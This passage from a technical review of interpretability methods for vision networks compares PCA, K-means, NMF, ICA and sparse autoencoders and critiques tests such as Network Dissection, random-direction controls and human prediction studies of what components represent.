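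The method may also cause some of the clustering. DINOv2's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and training lowers the reconstruction error most by placing many atoms in the high-variance directions. Requiring atoms to be averages of real activations could add to the clustering, since it keeps them out of directions where no activations lie.

### Sums of mixtures

The proposal by Fel, Wang and colleagues that tokens are mixtures of landmarks is part of what they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In the full version, the landmarks are arranged in groups. A token on a rabbit might use one group for kinds of animal, another for position and a third for depth. In each group, the token takes a weighted average of the landmarks, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Its activation is the sum of these averages:

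a = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i

Here Lᵢⱼ is landmark j of group i. Only a few groups are active for any token.

For example, one group might have the landmarks (0, 0) and (4, 0), and another (0, 0) and (0, 2). A token that is three quarters of the way along the first group and halfway along the second has the activation (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). The activations of all possible tokens fill a rectangle. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum.

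The main theoretical argument is that attention works similarly. Each head computes a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs, so the result always lies in a Minkowski sum. But a head computes new vectors for each image, so this does not show that all images share the same landmarks. A transformer also adds the results of other operations to the attention output.

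Fel, Wang and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from DINOv2's last layer. First, a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. The path would stay close if the region had any of many curved shapes, partly because it passes through real tokens.

The second piece of evidence is that reconstruction from ten landmarks per image matched the SAE. The comparison favours the landmarks because they are fitted to each image separately, while the SAE uses the same dictionary for all images. Nine principal components of the same image would do at least as well as ten landmarks, because PCA gives the best possible fit for that number of dimensions. The low error alone therefore does not show that tokens are mixtures.

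Finally, some landmarks tend to be active together, so blocks appear when similar landmarks are placed side by side. The hypothesis predicts such groups, but they could also arise because certain things often occur together in images.

Fel, Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They also prove that one layer's activations do not generally determine the groups. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. If the hypothesis is right, finding the true groups would require more information, such as the attention weights or the activations of earlier layers.

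### One curve feature or many?

Curve detectors are a clearer case of separate atoms that may belong together. InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a well-studied family of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, but the family doesn't cover every angle. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers and tested them with artificial curves. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the missing angles.

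One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the other two, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly a failure of the SAE. Gorton describes the work as very early, and it relies on examples. Kim and colleagues later found curve features covering all angles in the second layer of a vision transformer.

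The angles may nevertheless be divided among separate atoms because of how the SAE works. Suppose a network represents a curve at angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. If the SAE has 8 evenly spaced atoms and can use only one at a time, it leaves 15% of the squared length unexplained for an angle midway between two atoms. With 36 atoms, it leaves 0.8%. The SAE can therefore keep lowering its error by splitting the circle further, even though the circle lies in only two dimensions and describes a single property.

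Fel, Jacobs and colleagues avoid this splitting by grouping atoms into blocks. Only a few blocks may be active, but within an active block every coefficient can take any value, positive or negative. A block of two atoms would represent the whole circle exactly. In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves at every angle.

That block had 16 dimensions. As the angle changed, most of its activity followed waves with one, two or three cycles per full turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The two-cycle wave has the same value for a curve and its copy turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to both. Waves are expected here if every angle is treated alike, for the same reason that they arise across pixel positions.

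Describing DINOv3 activations took fewer bits with blocks than with an SAE, and blocks of two to four dimensions worked best. Much of the saving comes from having fewer active items to identify. Specifying which 6 of 3,000 atoms are active takes about 60 bits, while specifying which 2 of 1,000 three-atom blocks are active takes about 19. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

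In a test on artificial data made by adding points from circles, spheres and other shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary SAE recovered 53%. This test favours blocks because the data have the structure that blocks assume. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues hypothesise that real networks also have this structure.

A block can be interpreted by mapping where it is active and then running PCA on its contributions there. In a photograph of a rabbit, one block covers the face, and colouring the face by the block's principal components gives the nose and the eyes different colours. An ordinary SAE atom for the face has only one coefficient, which can vary in strength but cannot distinguish the two parts.

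## How can one tell whether a component matches a concept people recognise?

Component names such as "landing gear" or "forehead" start as guesses. A researcher looks at images on which a component has high values, notices something they share and picks a word for it. The images may also share something else, or the component may respond to things that none of them show. Researchers therefore check names against labelled images, people's predictions and randomly chosen directions. These tests leave the network unchanged, so they can show what a component responds to but not whether the network uses it.

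### The images with the highest values

To find a component's top-activating images, a researcher runs the network on a dataset and keeps the images that activate the component most, often about ten. The result is ambiguous because photographs usually contain many things at once. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably all show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

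Top images also show only the extreme of a component's activation range, which is a greater problem for dense components. If an atom is active on 250 images out of a million, its nine top images are 3.6% of the images that activate it. A principal component is active on all million, so its nine top images are 0.0009% of them.

A principal component also has two ends to inspect. If white shirts have high positive values and black shirts have high negative ones, a person who looks only at the positive end could mistake the component for a detector of white shirts. Sorting by absolute value would mix the two kinds of shirt and make the component look incoherent. The sign is arbitrary, so a program may list either end as the top.

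Even if a component's top images all show the same concept, the component may not respond whenever that concept appears. If a component is active on 100 photographs and 95 of them show dogs, its top images look like those of a dog detector. But if the dataset contains 10,000 photographs of dogs, the component misses about 99% of them.

### Overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units with a dataset in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The labels also include colours, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method scores a convolutional unit in four steps.

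1. Record the unit's value at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The counts run over the whole dataset, leaving out images without labels of the concept's category. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
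4. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 looks low, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it affects the number of detectors and not the ranking of networks. Even the units they display on the project's web page, with labels such as "dog" and "train", mostly score between 0.09 and 0.29.

The scores are low partly because the marked area is small. If a concept covers 30% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed about 0.5/30 ≈ 0.017, even if every marked pixel is correct. A component that perfectly separated objects from background would therefore fail the test if objects filled 30% of the pictures. The fixed threshold suits concepts that cover little of the dataset, and it discards most of the values of a dense component.

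Overlap can also mislead when a component activates outside the thing it depends on. The "Elsewhere" atoms of DINOv2 activate in the area around a rabbit, so their overlap with the label "rabbit" would be close to zero. They might overlap more with "grass", although grass without a rabbit does not activate them.

A unit also scores badly if it matches a concept that is missing from the list of labels. Bau and colleagues measured the effect by showing people 15 highlighted image patches per unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the list had too few words for simple colours and textures. In a middle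 layer, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

### Random directions as a control

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether the concepts that people saw in single units had anything to do with those units. They compared the images that activated single units most with those that activated random directions most. A random direction is a sum of all the units in a layer, with random weights. They used a network trained on handwritten digits and then AlexNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a property, as did those for a single unit. For example, one random direction in the digit network seemed sensitive to "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". They concluded that units are no better than random directions for interpreting a layer.

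Bau and colleagues tested this claim with their overlap score. They took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 new, mutually orthogonal directions. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and leave the network's predictions unchanged. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if concepts lay along most directions. Smaller rotations reduced it by less. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

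The two results differ mainly because the tests were different. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a few top images had something in common, and they could make up a description to fit each set. Bau and colleagues required a component to match a label from a fixed list, in the right part of each image and across the whole dataset.

The distribution of the activations can also make random directions look meaningful. If the first principal component carries half of a layer's variance, and a direction gives equal weight to all the principal components, the values along that direction have a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the first component. Many random directions will therefore partly reproduce the strongest pattern in the data, and their top images will resemble one another.

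A fifth of the concepts still had detectors after the full rotation, so finding a component that matches a label is weak evidence by itself. A better measure is how many more matches a method finds than the same number of random directions would give. The rotation experiment compares units only with random directions, and a good decomposition may find directions that match concepts better than either.

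The advantage of units does not seem to extend to DINOv2. In the coverage test by Olson and colleagues, no original unit scored above 0.99. Fewer than one would be expected to if units scored that high as often as random vectors did, so the units did no better than chance. This fits the argument that units are special axes in a network like AlexNet but not in a transformer's residual stream. But coverage measures agreement with groups of classes rather than with regions of an image, so a different test might favour the units.

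A random direction in a trained network still benefits from the training, so some researchers also compare with an untrained network.

### Can people predict the response to a new image?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people understand a unit well enough to predict what activates it. A participant sees nine images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. Between them are two new images, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

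The study covered 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Participants were right in about 80% of trials, with little difference between networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images, but neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. Participants did slightly worse on the two newest designs than on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so scale may still have smaller effects.

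Researchers also tried replacing the photographs on each side with synthetic images. A program makes each image by starting with random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's value. The result should contain only what the unit responds to, which would help people tell, for example, whether it responds to feathers or to birds. But these images helped people less than photographs did in every network tested.

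The main test is easy because it uses extreme images: for each unit, the strongly activating ones all come from roughly the top 200 in a dataset of more than a million. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two networks with new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's values. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where about 12,000 images still rank higher, and kept falling at the lower percentiles. With synthetic examples, accuracy was already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme images were not reliably easy in the harder tests.

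One objection is that the harder test would be unfair if a unit responded strongly to one thing and moderately to another. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the response values form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. However, a unit that responds strongly to one concept and weakly to several others could also have this distribution. A name based on its top images would then be incomplete, which the harder test is meant to reveal.

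Zimmermann and colleagues used the same data to test whether localised or sparse units are easier to understand. People did not do reliably better on units whose maps have a clear peak, or on units that are active on fewer images. These were brief additional analyses, and typical SAE atoms are far sparser than the units in the study, so the results do not rule out a benefit from stronger sparsity. Even so, measuring sparsity or active area is no substitute for testing people's understanding.

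Participants can predict the right image without identifying the right concept. Someone who mistakes the feather unit for a bird detector will still choose correctly whenever the feathers belong to a bird. With a principal component, a participant could also succeed by recognising only one end. For example, if one set of nine images shows skies and the other has no visible theme, the participant only needs to match the sky. Testing each end against images from the middle of the range would show whether people understand both.

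Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extends human tests to SAE features in six vision transformers. In the first test, people predict where a feature will fire on a new image, and in the second, they describe what it represents. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people, scored so that guessing has the same value for every network. Features of DINOv2, DINOv3 and two networks trained on images with captions were harder to interpret than those of same-sized networks trained on class labels. The two tests ranked the networks similarly. The first test makes sense only for features of patches, because a feature that fires only on registers has no location in the image.

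Interpretability was not related to performance on any benchmark examined. The longer Network Dissection study had concluded that interpretable units are relevant to how well a network's features transfer to other tasks. That study matched units to a list of labels and used older networks, so the link it found may depend on either choice.

### Scores based on image similarity

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an automatic score that works for any direction, whether it is a unit or comes from a decomposition. Their interpretability index is

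II(u) = the average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over pairs of the five top images of direction u

where sim measures how similar two images are. They tried three versions of sim. One compares average colours, and another gives 1 if the images have the same class label and 0 otherwise. The third and main version is LPIPS, which compares the activations that the two images produce in several layers of a separate trained network.

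If sim compares class labels, five photographs of dogs score 1. Replacing one with a car leaves 6 of the 10 pairs matching, so the index falls to 0.6. Photographs of a zebra, a striped shirt, a flag, a tiger and a pedestrian crossing score 0, although anyone can see that all five are striped. Five unrelated objects on blue backgrounds, however, would score well if sim compared colour. The usefulness of the index therefore depends on whether sim captures the kind of resemblance that matters for the component.

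To check LPIPS against people, Klindt and colleagues reran the trials of Zimmermann and colleagues by computer. In each trial, a program picked whichever of the two new images was more similar to its closest match among the nine strongly activating images. They measured how well the program predicted people's choices by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It reached at most 0.71 in early layers of ResNet50, and agreement was worse in later layers.

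This supports the index only indirectly, because the comparison tested whether LPIPS can predict a choice between two images, not whether people find directions with a higher index easier to understand. Klindt and colleagues then applied the index to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, whereas the human data came from networks trained on ImageNet. The index is a reasonable first filter for simple visual patterns, but there is little evidence that it works for the deep layers where people look for objects and parts.

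The index also uses only five images from the extreme of the range, so Klindt and colleagues ran their automatic prediction test with images from progressively narrower bands around the middle. Accuracy fell, as it had for people.

In their later paper on superposition, Klindt and colleagues explain why any score built from pairs of images can fail. Human judgements of similarity depend on context. Given the words "apple", "orange" and "android", someone thinking of fruit would say "android" is the odd one out, but someone thinking of operating systems would say "orange". People can infer the context from the whole set of examples, which a fixed similarity between two items cannot take into account. The paper also describes the automated test as strongly correlated with human judgement, which overstates the result for early layers, where the area was 0.71. It adds that automation has made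 it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares a similar score more directly with people's judgement. Its monosemanticity score is high if the images that activate a neuron resemble one another. In 1,000 questions, people compared the top images of two neurons. They agreed with the score in 93.5% of cases when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but in only 55.7% when the difference was below 0.1. The score can therefore distinguish a clear component from a muddled one, but a small difference between two components is weak evidence that people would find one clearer than the other. This agreement also doesn't show whether people could name the concept or predict a component's mid-range responses.

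*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) applied the monosemanticity score to a network that processes both images and text. In layer 15, SAE features scored 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language. The paper concludes that single-concept features are inherently harder for SAEs to learn in vision, and attributes this to training that treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. It therefore pushes features towards coherent regions of the image. The large gap in scores is evidence of a difference in the features only if a given score means the same for images as for text, which may not be true.

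### Automatic names

A similarity score does not identify what the images have in common. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reviews methods that also name the shared concept. One group extends Network Dissection by allowing combinations of labels, such as "cat OR dog". Combinations can describe a unit that responds to several things, but they also make accidental matches more likely. A list of 1,000 labels contains about half a million pairs, so it becomes more important to compare the results with those for random directions.

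Another group of methods uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, instead of labelled regions. CLIP can estimate how well any word fits an image, so the list of possible names can be much longer. One related method describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Other methods give the images that activate a unit most strongly to generative language models, which write free-text descriptions. Most of these approaches explain only a component's highest values, and a fluent description can make the component seem better understood than it is.

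Some researchers check a neuron's automatic description by comparing it with one that people wrote after viewing the images that activate the neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that this is unreliable because many neurons have no single correct description. They may respond to several unrelated things, or to a visual pattern that has no name. The paper recommends estimating how strongly the described concept is present in each image, then comparing these estimates with the neuron's activations.

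*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a related test. A model writes an explanation from five of the 20 images that most activate a neuron, then uses it to predict the neuron's values on five others from the same 20. The score rises as the predictions approach the real values. Visual neurons scored 0.148 on average, compared with 0.132 when the explanations were based on five randomly chosen examples. Using the most activating images therefore improved the explanations of visual neurons very little, whereas for text neurons the same change raised the score from 0.104 to 0.194. The test is hard in that all five test images strongly activate the neuron, so the model has to predict small differences between them. The test also cannot show whether the explanation separates these images from the rest of the dataset.

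Some neurons may not match any clear concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that a neuron's high values always reflect a well-defined function. It treats a proposed concept as a hypothesis, constructs new images containing that concept, and checks whether the neuron's value changes as expected. Such images can separate things that usually occur together in photographs. For the feather unit, images of a feather duster on a table and a plucked chicken would distinguish "feathers" from "bird".

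## Which decomposition gives more interpretable components on the same activations?

No decomposition has scored best on every measure. SAEs reconstruct activations most accurately for a given number of active coefficients, and a typical SAE feature matches fewer concepts than a typical principal component. The relative ranking of K-means, NMF and ICA varies between studies, depending on the network, the amount of data and the score.

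### What to hold equal

Among methods that use the same components for every input, PCA has the lowest squared error for a given number of components, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. An SAE may have 1,024 atoms and use only 16 of them for each input. Different inputs can use different atoms, so PCA's error with 16 components is not a lower limit for the SAE.

Suppose a code for the moving bump on the ring of 8 pixels may use only one coefficient per image. The leading principal component then leaves 72% of the variance unexplained. Letting each image use whichever of the six waves fits it best lowers this to 51%, and a dictionary of the 8 bumps lowers it to zero. Having suitable atoms therefore helps more than being able to choose among the waves. A comparison that lets an SAE choose its atoms for each input, but makes PCA use the same components throughout, can't separate these two advantages.

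A low error with few active coefficients is more impressive if the dictionary is small. A dictionary with one atom for every image would reconstruct the collection perfectly with one coefficient per image, but it would only be a copy of the data.

The number of components also affects interpretability scores. If a study counts the concepts that have at least one matching component, a method with 10,000 components has more chances of a match than a method with 100. If the study averages over components instead, a large dictionary can score lower than a small one because it has many vague components, even if its best components are more interpretable than any in the small one.

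### PCA, K-means and NMF on three classifiers

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three methods on the last layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet. They fitted each method separately to ten classes, with 16,000 images per class, and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the values for the three networks in that order.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
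| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
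| Distance of a reconstruction from the nearest real activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The paper describes sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but its numbers only make sense as the share that are zero. Otherwise PCA would score 1 and K-means, with k components, would score 1/k. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) followed the same approach with 20 components and also reported 0.95 for K-means, which is 1 − 1/20.

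If Fel, Boutin and colleagues also used about 20 components, then each ResNet50 activation had 20 active coefficients with PCA, about 11 with NMF and 1 with K-means. NMF's error was close to PCA's, 0.57 against 0.54, with roughly half as many active coefficients, while K-means had a clearly larger error.

Stability was measured by repeating each fit on different subsets of the images, matching components across fits and comparing their directions. PCA was the least stable on all three networks, partly because components with similar variances can mix differently in each subset.

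Measured by the distance between distributions, PCA did best on ResNet50 and NMF did best on EfficientNetV2, and the two tied on MobileNetV2. However, individual PCA reconstructions were always the furthest from real activations. PCA can return values that the network never produces, such as negative numbers after a ReLU, whereas K-means always returns the average of real activations.

None of the five measures tests whether people understand the components. Fel, Boutin and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise between PCA and K-means. For interpretability, they rely on earlier studies with people and on an example that shows image crops for the three most important components of the class "rabbit". They judge the NMF components to be particularly interpretable, but this example is weak evidence for a general ranking because it covers only one class, judged by eye.

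Fitting each class separately may also put PCA at a disadvantage. A classifier's last layer clusters the activations of each class, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues suspect that orthogonal components poorly describe the variation within these clusters. They add that orthogonality could be useful for studying all classes at once.

### K-means on one early layer

Klindt and colleagues scored the interpretability of single units and of directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, K-means and an SAE. Their index measures how similar a direction's five top images are, and K-means scored highest. The activations came from one early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over positions. Each K-means cluster centre served as a direction, so every image had a value along it, as it would for a unit or a principal component.

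The average index was −0.0159 for K-means and −0.0188 for the best SAE. The scale of the index is arbitrary, so these numbers rank the methods but don't measure how much they differ.

Within this layer, K-means directions had a higher average index than single units whichever layer of the comparison network supplied the similarities, and their average was about the same with 128, 256 or 512 clusters. Klindt and colleagues also split the 256 units into a more and a less interpretable half and ran K-means on each. The directions from the two halves scored about equally well, so even units that are hard to interpret individually can jointly encode interpretable directions.

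K-means directions also beat units in the automatic version of the prediction test, including when the images were less extreme. Their advantage was largest when the program judged similarity by average colour and smallest when it used class labels. The gain may therefore come more from simple visual properties than from objects, as expected in an early layer.

The index also suits K-means, because both favour groups of similar images. K-means isn't guaranteed a high score, though, because the index measures similarity with a different network. The index doesn't test whether the components together account for an image, so a method could score well and still poorly describe an image that contains several concepts. The index also uses only the positive end of each direction, which leaves out half of what a principal component represents.

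The result covers one early layer, small photographs and ten classes, so it can't show which method finds the clearest objects or parts in a deep layer.

### Where NMF does badly

NMF looked like a good compromise in the three classifiers, but two later studies ranked it below K-means. Pham and colleagues worked with a classifier that represents each kind of object as a three-dimensional box with thousands of feature vectors on its surface. It recognises a photograph by matching the activations from an image network to these vectors. They replaced each box's vectors with 20 components and compared three ways of finding the components.

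In Pham and colleagues' comparison, the choice of decomposition hardly affected accuracy, which was 99.4% with K-means and PCA and 99.3% with NMF, against 99.5% for the original classifier. The distance between the original and new distributions of features varied more, from 0.32 for K-means to 0.39 for PCA and 0.83 for NMF. On a similar measure, NMF matched or beat K-means on all three networks that Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested. Pham and colleagues chose K-means and treated its sparsity as a sign of interpretability, but they did not test the three sets of components on people.

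They compared their complete system with other concept-finding methods, using photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. Two of these methods, CRAFT and ICE, use NMF, and both were run on a ResNet50 with 20 components per class. ICE's components overlapped better with the outlined parts (0.115 against 0.065), while each of CRAFT's components kept more closely to a single part (0.483 against 0.983, where lower is better). The same type of decomposition can therefore give very different scores, for instance because ICE factorises the activations at an earlier stage than CRAFT, so we can learn little about a decomposition by comparing complete methods.

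In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) found NMF further behind. They decomposed CLIP's image embeddings for 500 ImageNet classes with methods including K-means, NMF and Varimax. Varimax rotates a set of components, such as the leading principal components, so that their weights become more concentrated. Because the rotation stays within the space the components span, it can improve on PCA's axes without making reconstruction less accurate.

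| Measure | Varimax | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy at classifying without further training (0.75 for CLIP itself) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Hoyer score of the coefficients (higher is sparser) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

NMF was last of the three on nine of the ten measures in the study, several of which concern editing the embeddings.

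Gordon and colleagues found a larger error for NMF than for K-means, which should not happen if all activations are non-negative. In that case, the cluster averages and coefficients of K-means are also non-negative, so every K-means solution satisfies the constraints of NMF, and the best NMF solution cannot have a larger error. Either the data contained negative values or the program stopped at a poor solution. The first explanation is likely because CLIP embeddings have values of both signs, while ResNet50's last layer follows a ReLU. If so, the result is a reason to avoid plain NMF on such embeddings, but it is not evidence against building images from parts that only add.

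### Satellite images at matched sparsity

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used two networks, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that summarise a year of satellite images for every 10-metre square of land as a vector of 64 or 128 numbers. Their main SAEs had 1,024 atoms, with an average of 16 active per square. They gave PCA, ICA and NMF 16 components each in the reconstruction test to match the number of active coefficients.

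A control SAE separates the benefit of choosing atoms from the benefit of learning them. Its atoms are fixed random vectors, and training adjusts only the encoder.

| Variance explained with 16 coefficients | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 principal components | 70% | 52% |
| SAE with random atoms | 78% | 54% |
| SAE with learned atoms | 97.3% | 91.6% |

The learned SAEs also beat ICA and NMF at every level of sparsity tested. Choosing among random atoms gave a small advantage over PCA, but most of the gain came from learning the atoms. The comparison still puts PCA at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had to use the same 16 components everywhere. However, PCA needs only the coefficients, while identifying which 16 of 1,024 atoms are active takes about 116 more bits per square.

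To test interpretability, Benson and colleagues compared each component with published maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland. They scored each component by how often it has a higher value on a square from the group than on a square from outside it, counting ties as half. A component unrelated to the group scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They counted a score of 0.65 or more as a match, and also counted components whose values were consistently lower inside the group.

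The median AlphaEarth unit matched 12 groups, and the median principal component matched 9. Of the features in one of the SAEs, 80% matched no group and only 8% matched exactly one, so 88% matched at most one. The SAE with random atoms did equally well on that last measure (89%), and more of its features matched at least one group (234 against 136).

Sparsity prevents most features from matching a broad group such as cropland, whatever they represent. Suppose a feature is active on a share q of the squares in a group and nowhere else. A square from the group then has a higher value than one from outside with probability q, and otherwise the two tie at zero. The score is q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2, so the feature must be active on at least 30% of the group to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 atoms active, an average feature is active on only 1.6% of all squares. A low number of matches is therefore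 evidence that a feature is narrow, but not that it has a clear meaning.

The dense units were better at detecting a given concept. Benson and colleagues picked the most specific matching feature for each group, and the average score of the chosen features was 0.75 for the SAE and 0.84 for the units. But the chosen units also matched a median of 8 groups, while each chosen SAE feature matched only its own.

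The components also differed in how far they extended across the map. Benson and colleagues measured the distance at which a component's values at two places are no longer strongly correlated. The median was 1,240 km for units, 200 to 270 km for components from PCA, ICA and NMF, and 20 to 33 km for SAE features. The random atoms had a median of 23 km, so this difference also follows from sparsity.

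Their closer analysis found that the leading SAE features largely split the leading principal components by region, and each feature covers one region of the world. A dense, far-reaching component and a set of sparse, regional features can therefore describe the same variation. A researcher who finds 20 regional features has not necessarily found 20 properties that PCA missed.

### Brain responses to photographs

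The same methods apply to brain recordings, with voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in place of units. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) used scans of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. It decomposed the responses of each visual brain region separately and examined the photographs with the highest values on each component.

Wasserman and colleagues used language and vision models to propose about 1,300 concepts and label every photograph with those it contained. The concepts came from the most coherent components of every method, which makes the list less likely to favour one method. A concept counted as found if some component scored above 0.5 for it, meaning that roughly half of the component's top photographs showed the concept. Scores for rare concepts were adjusted upward. In a second round, they added responses that a network predicted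 for about 120,000 more photographs.

| Method | Concepts found, measured responses only | Concepts found, with predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |

ICA came last with measured responses alone, but with predicted responses it nearly caught up with the SAE. The voxels' count doubled, and because voxels need no fitting, that increase can only have come from having more photographs to search and cleaner responses. The SAE's count also roughly doubled, but ICA's grew nineteenfold. ICA probably gained mostly from a better fit, since the higher-order statistics it uses are hard to estimate from a few noisy examples.

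The methods had different numbers of components. In a separate count that excluded near-duplicates, about 9,000 SAE components matched a concept, compared with 226 for ICA. ICA therefore covered almost as many concepts with far fewer components, and would be easier to inspect by hand. The SAE still found more concepts at a stricter threshold of 0.8 (51 against 34). Combining the two methods raised the total at the lower threshold to 250, so each found some concepts the other missed.

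PCA yielded fewer concepts than single voxels did in both rounds, but this comparison is also uneven because each person's scan has about 40,000 voxels and PCA returns far fewer components. Testing random directions in equal numbers would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

Wasserman and colleagues also report that the SAE's patterns occupied more compact areas of the brain than ICA's. They judged this from brain maps, without a measure such as the inverse participation ratio. The SAE had no information about voxel locations, so it must have grouped neighbouring voxels because they respond alike.

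### Two checks from language models

The satellite study did not test PCA with an adaptive selection of components, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) did so on language models. It compared SAEs that use 64 active atoms with both the first 64 principal components and an adaptive selection of 64 components. The SAEs had lower error in both comparisons.

In the language model GPT-2, the SAE left about 14% of the variance unexplained, not counting the first principal component. Delisle and Tan exclude this component because it accounts for 97% of the total variance, so reconstructing it alone would give a high score. When it is included, as is usual, the SAE's unexplained share is only about 0.4%. Vision studies that report variance explained could have the same problem wherever one component dominates.

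The other gap is how far different methods find the same directions. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared ICA with published SAEs on three language models. Many ICA directions closely matched an SAE atom, but others matched no single atom well. ICA components often responded to a range of words related to a concept, while SAE features more often responded to particular words.

Liu and Han also blame ICA's weak reputation in this field partly on standard programs, which often fail to converge for large models. A low score for ICA can therefore result from a poor fit, as the brain recordings also suggest.

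### Which rankings hold?

The results are most consistent on reconstruction. PCA reconstructs activations most accurately when all methods have the same number of components, as the theorem requires. Learned sparse dictionaries do better when all methods have the same number of active coefficients, both on satellite images and in language models. Neither result shows which components people would understand. In the three-dimensional classifier, components from three different methods kept almost all of the accuracy, so accuracy doesn't help choose between them.

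Principal components also tend to be less specific than SAE features. They match many concepts at once in satellite data and few concepts well in brain recordings. But random atoms with the same sparsity were as specific as learned ones, so specificity does not show that a method has found the network's own features.

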